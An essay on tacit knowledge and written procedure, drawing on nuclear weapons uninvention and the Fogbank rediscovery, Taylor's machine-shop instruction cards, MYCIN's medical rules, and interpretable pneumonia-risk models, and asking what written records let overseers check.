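Other evidence counts against the argument. The first tests of all the foreign programmes seem to have succeeded. The Soviet Union, France and China all built weapons without working closely with anyone who had already done so, whereas every successful laser group in Collins's study had contact with a laboratory whose laser worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe these programmes as closer to reinvention than to copying. They also admit that the time each programme took is weak evidence, because every foreign programme had to spend much of that time producing its own nuclear material, and some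 governments were in more of a hurry than others. For that reason they decline to say how long design alone takes.

By the 1980s a government could buy machines and software for much of the work that earlier teams had done by hand. Iraq did this, and it also had plenty of money and computing power and had searched the published literature thoroughly. Its programme began in the mid-1970s but had not produced a weapon by the time international inspectors examined it in detail after the 1991 Gulf War. One assessment blamed a "lack of skilled personnel". An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also put a reactor out of action and forced Iraq to obtain its nuclear material in a harder way, so the case does not show how much of the failure was due to missing skill.

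### Objections to the argument

American designers had a motive for stressing judgment. Governments were considering a permanent ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that no computer program could replace a test was an argument against the ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Even the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were sufficient, and some gave good reasons why they were not.

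Most of the interviewees had also worked only on sophisticated weapons, whose performance could be very sensitive to small changes. Older and simpler designs were more forgiving, so their makers may have needed less judgment. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a group with little specialised skill could make a crude weapon if it obtained the nuclear material. He later put his name to an analysis that gave more weight to the knowledge and skill such a group would need. The two authors could not rule out that little specialised skill would be enough to make a crude weapon.

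They qualified the idea of uninvention in other ways. Anyone who tried again after a long pause would know that the task was possible, which the first builders did not, and the civilian nuclear industry would keep some of the relevant skills alive. Lasting disarmament would therefore also require control over nuclear materials, and governments would have to believe that they were safer without the weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also involves its materials, its institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

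Sims (2007) argues that knowledge of weapons design was spread over many specialties, not held by a small group of designers, and that it changed form instead of dying with them. If he is right, counting the experienced designers who retire overstates what a laboratory loses. Los Alamos National Laboratory's description of its current work fits his view fairly well. The laboratory's staff expose metals and explosives to high pressures and temperatures, and they design, build and evaluate thousands of prototype components a year. This work gives them practical experience, although not of a nuclear explosion. Sims's argument is stronger against the fear that open laboratories will gradually lose knowledge than against the original claim about uninvention, which supposes that both design and production have stopped.

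### Certifying weapons without testing them

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that some uninvention could happen by accident in countries that kept their weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia had all stopped testing by 1995, and their future designers would have to rely more heavily on computer programs. During an earlier pause, a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years, confidence in the programs grew while some senior staff left. One veteran said of the calculations that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that designers had severely underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many American weapons.

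By the 1990s, programs and computers had improved greatly and could now show a simulated explosion as a picture. The paper predicted that this would make people trust the programs even more. At a meeting of 22 current and retired Los Alamos staff in 1993, one participant warned that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs. The designers worried that their successors would inherit the programs without having seen them fail. A warning in the manual would help only with failures somebody had already noticed.

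By then Congress had passed a law requiring the government to find a way to maintain its weapons without nuclear tests. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the system worked that year. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, replaced ageing parts to make a weapon last another 20 to 30 years. Its laboratories and plants then had to certify that the changes had not harmed the weapon's yield, safety or reliability. They relied on experiments, non-nuclear tests and analysis, including computer models. The Defense Department set the requirements and reviewed the work.

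Officials still relied on past nuclear tests when judging new materials and warheads. In 2000 the NNSA considered replacing one material with a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make. The Navy strongly preferred the original because of its record in nuclear tests, and the models at Los Alamos were not good enough to show conclusively that the substitute would behave the same way. By 2007 the models had improved and could support more confidence. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a senior defence official who said in 2020 that a planned new warhead would need no nuclear testing because it was based on designs that had already been tested.

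Reviewers also needed expertise. While the NNSA was refurbishing the B61 bomb, one Air Force officer was responsible for following its work. GAO found that he did not alert the Air Force to significant concerns about the testing. Air Force officials said this was because he lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the role. The Air Force asked for more tests only after production had begun.

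### Making Fogbank again

The Navy wanted to keep the material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. Its composition, use and manufacturing process are secret, but officials have said a good deal about the trouble they had making it again. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee produced Fogbank in the 1980s. Production ended in the early 1990s, and the government later dismantled the facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the NNSA decided to make more for refurbished W76 warheads. GAO reported that the agency had by then lost the knowledge to make it, because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left.

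The NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks. To reduce that risk, it planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and look into a substitute material.

GAO found that the NNSA carried out none of these plans effectively. The new plant started work about a year late, which left only half the planned time for practice. Its schedule had been unrealistic. A dispute over safety rules also hampered the plant, and the manager of the warhead programme had no authority to settle it. The NNSA stopped using the pilot plant in 2003 because it had moved the money to other weapons, and it paid for more work there only in 2004. That work was valuable because it showed that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. The NNSA had set the substitute aside early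 because it was confident that it could repeat what it had done before, even though its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against relying on past success.

In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems added $69 million to the cost. According to GAO's breakdown, only $22 million of this went on solving the production problems, while $23 million went on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping a warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, a popular account of the episode, gives the impression that the government spent the full $69 million on rediscovering how to make Fogbank.

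### The impurity nobody had recorded

A 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal explained what had gone wrong. According to The War Zone, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new Fogbank came out purer than the old. Modern cleaning removed more of a particular impurity than the old methods had, and the material did not work as intended without it. The first makers had not understood this, so they had neither documented the impurity nor controlled its level.

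Missing records and retired staff explain why the NNSA had to relearn things that people had once known, but they do not explain this failure. Nobody in the 1980s knew that the impurity mattered, so even a complete archive would have left that out. The retired staff could probably have made good Fogbank with their old equipment, because the old cleaning method would have left the impurity in place. Once the cleaning method changed, they might not have been able to work out from experience what was wrong. They were in much the same position as the laser builders who did not realise that their transformers mattered. By contrast, a copied file of neural-network weights includes every feature of the original, even those nobody has noticed.

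An inspector in the 1980s could not have learned about the impurity by demanding fuller records. Someone would have had to experiment, for example by changing the cleaning method and testing the product, or compare samples of old and new Fogbank in detail.

### Lost knowledge or poor management

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces answers in which the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. The agency said it had run into the ordinary difficulties of building a complicated production line from nothing, and that retirements had made them worse. It had an interest in reassuring Congress and the Navy, and Los Alamos, one of its own laboratories, titled an article about the episode *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. But the denial could be partly true. The recipe did not mention the impurity, so the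 NNSA might have had the recipe and still failed.

GAO put most of the blame on management. It thought the NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost if it had carried out its own precautions, and it noted that the new plant started a year late, which matched the delay to the whole programme. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaigning group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, reaches a similar view. It says people had at various times used Fogbank as evidence that refurbishing old warheads would fail in the long run and that the country needed new ones. The group concluded from the Los Alamos article that the NNSA had only needed to put more emphasis on restarting production.

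The dates support the case against management. The NNSA had planned to open the new plant in March 2005 and allowed two years to perfect the process. The plant opened about a year late, and the agency said that it had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. Relearning the process therefore took roughly the two years that the NNSA had allowed, even with the undocumented impurity. If the plant had opened on time and work had gone at the same pace, good Fogbank would have been available in the spring of 2007, several months before the first warhead was due. That pace may have depended on the extra staff and attention that the emergency brought. Still, poor management explains why the NNSA ran out of the time it needed to recover the missing knowledge.

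Fogbank is an imperfect test of uninvention because the break in production lasted much less than two generations and the government never stopped employing weapons scientists. Within those limits, the case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction that people who restart a process from old documents will have to rediscover part of it. It also supports Sims, because a mostly new team recovered the process and came to understand it better than its inventors had. In March 2020, The War Zone reports, one of the auditors' directors cited the episode to Congress as a warning when discussing explosives that the NNSA had not made on a large scale since 1993.

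Once the new team understood the impurity, they worked out how much of it Fogbank needed, added that amount in a separate step and monitored the level. The written process now includes an instruction that the original makers could not have given.

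## Machine shops: writing down the worker's skill in order to supervise it

The staff who restarted Fogbank production wrote down what they learned so that they could make the material reliably. Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who had trained as a machinist, wanted written instructions mainly so that managers could supervise workers. He thought managers could not judge their workers' output because the workers knew far more about the job, and from 1880 he tried to move the knowledge managers needed for this into the office.

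### Why foremen could not judge a day's work

In 1878 Taylor joined the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia. He soon took charge of the lathes, machines that spin a piece of metal against a cutting tool. Taylor (1911) recalls in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that the workers really ran the shop. They had agreed on a pace for every machine, about a third of what he considered a good day's work, and they drove out newcomers who would not keep to it.

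Taylor called this soldiering, which meant working slowly while hiding how fast the work could go. He blamed some of it on laziness but thought most of it was a sensible response to how employers set pay. An employer usually had a fixed idea of what a machinist should earn in a day. If a man paid by the piece doubled his output, the employer cut the price per piece until he earned about the same as before. Foremen could judge how fast a job could be done only from their own fading experience, casual observation and records of the fastest times, so the men took care that nobody set a new record. Taylor once timed a labourer who pushed a full wheelbarrow briskly, even uphill, then walked back with the empty one at a mile an hour, tiring himself out with the effort of going slowly.

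Taylor spent about three years trying to break the agreement. He dismissed men, cut wages and trained beginners, while the machinists broke their machines and blamed him for overloading them. Output rose, doubling on many machines, but he thought the gain hardly worth the hostility. When friends in the shop asked for his advice, he told them that in their position he would resist too. He decided that the main obstacle was the managers' ignorance of what a proper day's work was, and he reckoned that the men under him together had ten times his knowledge and skill.

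Nearly all of this rests on Taylor's word. He estimated the figure of one third as a foreman, when, by his own account, he had no way to measure a full day's work.

### Twenty-six years of cutting metal

For each job, a machinist had to decide how fast to run the machine and what feed to use. The feed sets the thickness of the shaving the tool removes. In 1880 the company's president let Taylor run experiments on both questions. Taylor expected them to take no more than six months, but they continued, with interruptions, for about 26 years. He and his colleagues fitted out ten experimental machines and recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments. They cut more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel into chips and spent an estimated $150,000 to $200,000.

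They found that twelve variables affected the answer. The hardness of the metal mattered most, since a lathe could cut very soft steel a hundred times as fast as the hardest material they listed. A heavy stream of water on the tool let the lathe cut 41 percent faster. To study one variable, they had to hold the other eleven constant, which Taylor found much harder than measuring the twelfth.

Taylor described the method in *On the Art of Cutting Metals* (1906), parts of which *Machine Work Study* (2020) reproduces. The experimenters made a set of identical tools and ran each for 20 minutes, a little faster than the one before, until they found the speed that completely ruined a tool in that time. If one kind of steel failed at 55 feet a minute and another at 50, the first was better by that ratio. They needed about 14 years to settle on this test. Before that, they had spent six months judging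 tools by a slight discolouration near the edge, which was a poor guide. Taylor admitted that, with what he knew by 1906, he could have done all the work in four or five years.

They then fitted formulas to the results. One of the simplest gives the cutting speed V that a tool can stand if it has to last for a time T:

V = 90 / T^(1/8)

Because the exponent is small, speed depends only weakly on tool life. A machinist who regrinds the tool every 20 minutes instead of every 90 can run the lathe faster by a factor of (90/20)^(1/8), or about 1.2, which matches the figure Taylor gives elsewhere.

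Taylor described his system as gathering the workers' traditional knowledge and reducing it to rules. For simpler trades he recommended something like that, with an observer timing ten or fifteen skilled men, picking out the quickest way of making each movement and combining these into a standard method. But the metal-cutting formulas came from experiments that ruined tools, and nobody had to find out how a good machinist chose his speed. The experiments did not depend on machinists being willing or able to explain their methods, and they left the machinists' reasoning unrecorded.

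### Slide rules and instruction cards

At first the formulas were useless in a workshop, because a good mathematician needed between two and six hours to solve one problem, often longer than the job itself. Well-known mathematicians told Taylor that trial and error was the only way to solve a problem with twelve variables. His colleague Carl Barth eventually built a slide rule that gave an answer in under half a minute. The Collection of Historical Scientific Instruments' *Barth's feed-speed slide rule* explains how to use a version patented in 1904. The user moves the strips to match the drive belt, the diameter of the work, the depth of the cut and the time the tool must last. The strips' final positions show which combinations of speed and feed are efficient, and the user picks the nearest one that the machine can provide.

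A mechanic could do this without knowing any mathematics. He could read the answer but not see the reasons for it, which only a few people in the office understood.

Planners put the results on instruction cards. According to *Shop Management*, a paper Taylor read to American engineers in 1903, a card specified the tools, where each cut should start, its depth, speed and feed, the time allowed for each operation, and the rate of pay for finishing on time. A "speed boss" stood by to see that the machinist followed the card, and did the job himself if the machinist said it was impossible.

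Before these cards, a manager could only demand more output, and a worker could answer that he was already doing his best. With a card, the manager could check whether the driving belt was in the right position and the feed was correct. Taylor valued this partly as a weapon against trade unions. A union could plausibly tell its members not to work so fast, but he thought it would never dare forbid them to use a particular feed.

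Taylor claimed very large gains. In one demonstration, his method produced parts two and a half to nine times as fast as a skilled mechanic who had been making them on the same lathe for more than ten years. But Taylor's team had also altered the pulleys that drove the lathe and reshaped and re-treated the tools, changes he conceded a machinist often had no power to make. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the delay came from the mechanic's judgment.

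### What the cards left out

Taylor thought time study could profitably cover every kind of work except "such operations as take place in the head of the worker". His instruction cards sometimes gave the name of a person to ask for further directions. Writing a card also required someone who could do the job. At Midvale he asked an assistant to write one for overhauling boilers. The assistant was new to such work and failed, so Taylor overhauled a set himself, timed every step and wrote several pages of instructions.

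Staffing at the Bethlehem Steel machine shop roughly indicates how much skill the cards replaced. When Taylor left, former labourers made up about 95 percent of the men on the bonus system who ran the roughing machines, which remove most of the surplus metal, and about 25 percent of those who ran the finishing machines. Finishing probably still needed judgment that the cards did not supply.

Those labourers earned more than before, though less than skilled machinists. The machinists lost much of the planning that had made their work skilled, because Taylor wanted "all possible brain work" moved to the planning department. They also lost a bargaining advantage. While only they knew how long a job should take, an employer who wanted more output had to persuade or fight them. Once the office had its own figure for how long a job should take, it could also hire cheaper men to do the work.

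For one job, Taylor's team supervised a skill without writing it down. About 120 young women at a factory inspected steel balls for bicycle bearings, rolling them across the back of the hand under a strong light to find tiny flaws. Every few days the foreman prepared a batch with a known number of defective balls and passed it off as ordinary work. He could then measure how many the inspectors missed without needing to know how they spotted the rest. By Taylor's account, after this and other changes, 35 women did the work of 120 with two-thirds greater accuracy. The company kept those with the quickest perception and laid off many who were intelligent, hard-working and trustworthy.

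### Two ways to automate a machine tool

After the Second World War, engineers tried to automate machine tools. They already knew how to make a machine follow signals from a tape, but they still had to get a machinist's skill onto the tape. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) compares two solutions.

General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's motions. When the tape was played back, the machine repeated those motions and made identical parts. The tape did not record why the machinist made each motion, so if he had slowed down at one corner, a manager could not tell from the recording whether the metal had required it or he had been deliberately working slowly.

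In numerical control, a programmer turned the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the part, worked out the path of the cutting tool, and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. An engineer could check the program against the drawing and change a dimension without asking a machinist to cut a new part. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first machine three years later.

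Few of the MIT engineers had worked as machinists, and Noble says they assumed they could easily reproduce a machinist's skill. They soon found that preparing the tapes was the hardest part. A machinist had guided his cuts with his hands, ears and eyes, so programmers in the office had to anticipate what he would have noticed at the machine. APT, the programming language that the Air Force made standard, needed large computers and highly skilled programmers, and it remained unreliable for a long time.

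### Did managers choose it for control?

Noble argues that numerical control won partly because it took skill, and control over skill, off the shop floor. Record-playback still needed a machinist to make the first part, so he kept some power over how the job was done and how long it took. Noble cites a sociologist who surveyed large metalworking shops in the late 1960s and saw planning and control move from the shop floor to the office. But this is evidence of the new machines' effects, and managers may have welcomed those effects without having chosen the machines for that reason.

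Aircraft design supplied a technical reason for the choice. The Air Force wanted wing panels and other parts with complicated curved surfaces, and it required a programming language that could direct a tool along up to five axes at once. Record-playback could only repeat what a machinist had cut, so it could not reproduce a surface that nobody could cut accurately by hand.

The armed forces spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and the Air Force paid to install more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. Until then only one toolmaker had put its own money into the idea. This spending makes it hard to argue that numerical control won simply on cost. It also weakens the claim about managers, because an aircraft company had good reason to adopt machines that its main customer wanted and paid for, whatever it thought of its machinists. The Air Force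 itself preferred standard programs because different factories could share them and change them quickly in wartime.

Noble developed his case in *Forces of Production*, first published in 1984, which the Society for the History of Technology says had a "distinctly polarized reception". Kuttner and Fallows both criticised it in *The New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool company, agreed that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting. But he said they owned fewer than 10 percent of the machines, and that in the small workshops that had most of them, numerical control had done "the opposite of deskilling". Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skill. Noble's stated position is less fatalistic, since he writes in the preface that technology offers a range of possibilities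 from which people choose (Noble, 2011). Kuttner's workshops fit that view quite well, because machinists lost control to a written program only where somebody else wrote it.

### What it costs to write things down

Taylor's work was expensive, and most employers never attempted anything like it. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offer a general explanation. They are sceptical of the way other economists use the idea of tacit knowledge, and argue that much knowledge stays unwritten because writing it down costs more than it returns. On this view, codification pays when

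number of uses × saving per use > cost of writing

The boiler instructions, for example, cut the cost of an overhaul from $62 to $11. If they had cost $500 to prepare, they would have paid for themselves at the tenth overhaul. A factory with one set of boilers and no plans to buy more might sensibly have left the job to whoever knew how to do it.

The metal-cutting experiments make it harder to judge whether writing down a skill is worthwhile, because using the document also takes effort. Until Barth made his slide rule, that effort outweighed the benefit on most jobs. Nobody can be sure in advance how much time and money the work will take, either. Taylor said he would never have received permission if the company had known the work would take longer than six months, even though the first six months more than repaid their cost.

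*Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, a later article that uses the economists' framework, discusses it alongside Polanyi's account and the view that truth exists, at best, only within a particular social group. If that last view is right, a company that pays for a document may still lack the shared practice that gives the words their meaning. Cost is also irrelevant for knowledge that Collins thinks nobody can make explicit. The economists' argument is therefore most convincing for knowledge that somebody could write down given enough reason, including much of what Taylor's planners put on their cards.

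Whether a skill is worth writing down also depends on who has to do it and who benefits. Taylor noticed that a machinist who discovered a better method would almost certainly keep it secret, because he could earn more while nobody else knew it. Writing it down might have taken him an evening and lost him his advantage over the other men, while most of the benefit went to his employer. Taylor offered bonuses for following the cards, but management still decided how much work a day's task should contain. According to American Heritage, within a few years of Taylor's death in 1915 the unions had largely stopped opposing his ideas and asked instead for a say in what counted as a fair day's work.

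## Medical decision rules: errors that could be caught because they were written

Taylor's instruction cards gave a machinist the speed and feed for a job but not the reasons for them. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University ran into the same problem when they turned medical specialists' know-how into rules for a computer. Their program, MYCIN, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Anyone could read its rules, and a specialist who saw a mistake could correct it. But the rules left out much of what a reader needed to judge whether they were right.

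### Reading MYCIN's rules

Each rule linked conditions to a conclusion. One covered patients with bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, when doctors had only circumstantial evidence about which bacterium was responsible. If such a patient was taking steroids, the program counted this as evidence for *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.4, and for *Klebsiella*, with a strength of 0.2.

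A doctor who wondered why the program was asking about steroids could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After a consultation, the doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion and get the number of the rule responsible. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. The displays also helped specialists trace a conclusion they disagreed with to a particular rule.

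William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, later tried to use the rules to teach medical students and was surprised by how little the displays helped them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, explains that the program treated WHY as a question about which rule needed the information. It could not tell a student why the rule was correct, because nobody had recorded the reason. A number like 0.4 generally combined how likely a bacterium was with how important it was to consider that bacterium when choosing treatment, and a reader could not separate the two.

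### The tetracycline rule

One of the simplest rules told the program not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight. In Clancey's *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), where he remembers the age as seven, he recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant, but he could not see why it was correct. His 1983 article supplies the missing steps:

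tetracycline given to a young child → the drug binds in growing bone → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change to the body → do not prescribe

A doctor who knows these steps also knows when to break the rule. If a child has an infection that may be fatal, a drug that could cure it is worth giving even if it discolours the child's teeth. The rule contains only the age and the prohibition, so a program that applies it will withhold the drug from that child too. An inspector reading the rule could not notice the problem without already knowing about the teeth.

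Clancey found that doctors often could not explain rules they believed and followed, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reciting steps they normally went through. This suggests that the specialists had not simply forgotten to mention their reasons. The steps between the child's age and the decision are the same for almost every patient, so an experienced doctor does not need to think about them. This knowledge was only mildly tacit, because anyone could look up the chemistry.

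Writing the reasons down raises other difficulties. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds, and somebody has to decide where to stop. A false reason can also be useful. Teachers told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited the explanation, but the sign remained useful. By 1993 Clancey had come to see a written justification as a record of why the designers had chosen a rule and what had been wrong with the previous version, rather than as proof that the rule was right. An overseer comparing versions would also want that record.

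### Changing one rule at a time

MYCIN's rules were only partly independent, though programmers at first thought they could change each one separately. One rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17. This check was there to stop the program from asking whether a small child drank. It had no medical bearing on the conclusion but looked like any other condition, and an editor who removed it as irrelevant would have introduced a fault. The order of the rules also mattered, because the program tried them in the order people had entered them, and this decided which questions it asked first.

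A set of rules can be readable line by line without recording why it is arranged as it is. When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised the rules in a new system that kept medical facts apart from the order of reasoning, they needed many hours with the original authors, who were still available, to work out what each condition was for. Restarting Fogbank production was harder partly because most of the people who had made the material had left.

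The people who wrote MYCIN's rules knew what they had meant by each one. In the 1990s, researchers began extracting medical rules directly from patients' records, and those rules had no author to consult.

### A rule that asthma protects patients

Doctors who diagnose pneumonia have to decide whether to admit the patient to hospital. A Pittsburgh project aimed to identify patients who could safely stay at home, which would save money and usually suit them better. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 percent had died. The researchers built each model from 9,847 cases, using 46 findings such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma, then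 tested it on the other 4,352.

One of the eight was a program that searched the records for rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives as an example the rule that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen is above 47.5 is at low risk. The researchers hoped for a model simple enough for a doctor to work through on paper. When the program treated all mistakes as equally bad, its rules classified 90 percent of the test patients correctly but labeled 422 of the 451 who died as low-risk. The researchers then made it count that kind of mistake as 30 times worse than the opposite kind. The new rules classified only 45 percent correctly, but just 15 of the 1,521 patients they labeled low-risk died, about the death rate the project's doctors were willing to accept.

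On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The pattern in the records was real, but a doctor who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that produced it.

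Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption behind this error in print. Their data covered only people in hospital, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They knew that sending patients home at random would provide the ideal evidence but would be unethical. The doctors learned from the asthma rule that the assumption failed for a specific group. The 1997 paper does not report the rule. The story comes from an account that Rich Caruana, who worked on the original project, published with new colleagues in 2015.

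### The network the project set aside

Caruana and colleagues describe neural networks as the most accurate models in the project. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had certainly learned it too. The project's researchers could have repaired this, such as by retraining a network without the asthmatic patients, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. If pregnant women had also received prompt treatment and survived more often, for example, a network might recommend sending them home.

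The project chose logistic regression, an older statistical method that gives each finding a weight and adds up the results. The regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it from negative to positive.

A doctor could compare any condition in the 1997 study's rules with what she knew about pneumonia, but a single weight in the study's neural network had no medical meaning she could check, because its effect depended on many other weights. Size does not explain this difference. The network had only about 600 weights, and the rule sets were nearly as large, with an average of 204 rules containing about 475 conditions.

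The network may have been more readable than the project believed. Someone could have given it pairs of invented patients who differed only in asthma and compared the predicted risks. That test would have exposed the asthma pattern, and the experimenters could have repeated it for the other 45 findings. It would have been less reliable for patterns that appear only in combination, such as a risk that falls with age in cancer patients but rises with age in everyone else. There are 1,035 possible pairs of findings and far more combinations of three. Interpretability researchers now try to find such patterns in a network's internal states, but Cooper and colleagues considered it difficult to inspect a trained network at all.

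The rules did not reveal everything the network might have learned. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract about this work, the network probably also treated chest pain and heart disease as signs of lower risk. Nobody suspected this in the 1990s, because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. By luck, the asthma rule alerted the researchers to one fault, and they were right to infer that there might be others.

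### A readable model and its accuracy

The model that revealed the other patterns was a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It gives each finding its own curve and adds the results to a baseline:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at, and each g is a coloured chart for a pair of findings. The pneumonia model had 46 graphs and 10 charts. With a baseline of about −2.2, a patient who is average in every respect has a 10 percent chance of dying. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises that chance to about 23 percent or more.

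Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in one of the graphs. An expert could delete that graph, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the other 55 terms. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The odd shape of the heart-rate graph revealed a flaw in the hospitals' data. The records contained no rates between 40 and 120 because every normal or missing rate had been coded as zero.

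The graphs show which patterns the model uses but not why they exist. Recognising that the pattern in the asthma graph was dangerous still required knowing how hospitals treat asthmatics, just as understanding the tetracycline rule required knowing the drug's effect on teeth. Whether a pattern is an error also depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out in his lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under normal care.

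Researchers usually compare such models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The project had a second dataset of 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used this dataset to predict death, severe complications or certain emergency admissions to intensive care.

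| Model | Death (14,199 patients) | Death or other dire outcome (2,287 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Rule learner | not given | 0.851 |
| Best neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |
| Additive model with interactions | 0.858 | not tested |

The network's figure for the larger dataset is approximate because Caruana and colleagues say only that it beat logistic regression by about 0.02. On that evidence, the readable model was about as accurate as the network. The 1997 comparison, which used a different measure, found even less difference between the methods. All eight error rates were within one percentage point of one another, and the researchers calculated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from the others would usually take hundreds of thousands of patients.

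In the 1990s, the project may have given up little accuracy by choosing models that people could read. On the smaller dataset, the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression only 0.774, but logistic regression had reached 0.828 when the researchers trained it on 1,200 cases instead of the full 1,601. They suspected that their method of choosing variables had caused the drop. The rule learner, which was also readable, scored so close to the network that the difference could have been chance.

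Small differences can still matter when a disease is common. The 2005 paper estimated that following the network would have meant admitting 292 of the 686 test patients, while doctors had admitted 406. Five of the patients who would have been sent home under the network had a dire outcome, the same number as among those doctors did send home. But many of the patients in the network's group had been in hospital, so the estimate assumes that they would have done equally well without hospital care, an assumption that failed for asthma.

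The method also becomes harder to read as it grows. Caruana and colleagues used it to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with nearly 200,000 training cases and 3,956 findings per patient. It matched the best unreadable method they tried, with an AUC of 0.783. But the model had more than 4,000 terms, so they suggested that doctors look at only the most important ones for each patient. Doctors can read these terms only because each finding has a name, such as age or heart rate. A single pixel in an X-ray has no comparable meaning, so a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of its effect.

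### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Many medical devices now contain models that nobody can read in this way, and their makers want to keep improving them after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer includes the plan in its original application, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA published final guidance on AI devices in December 2024 and replaced it with a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

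The plan has three main parts, which Vecchione summarises in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. An inspector can read the plan before any change is made and later check whether the manufacturer followed it. The plan sets out the procedure for changing the model, but none of its three parts describes what the model learns when the manufacturer retrains it.

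Suppose a company sold a neural network for pneumonia and planned to retrain it every year on new hospital records. The company might promise to release an update only if its AUC on a fresh set of patients stayed above 0.85. A network that had learned the asthma pattern would pass, because the fresh patients would have received the same intensive care as the earlier ones. It would score slightly higher than a repaired network, because predicting that asthmatics survive would raise its AUC.

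Performance tests work well when the tester knows the right answers independently, as Taylor's foreman did with his prepared batches of steel balls. But the pneumonia records don't show what would have happened to the asthmatic patients at home. A regulator could ask a company to look for such problems in advance, but somebody would have to think of them first.

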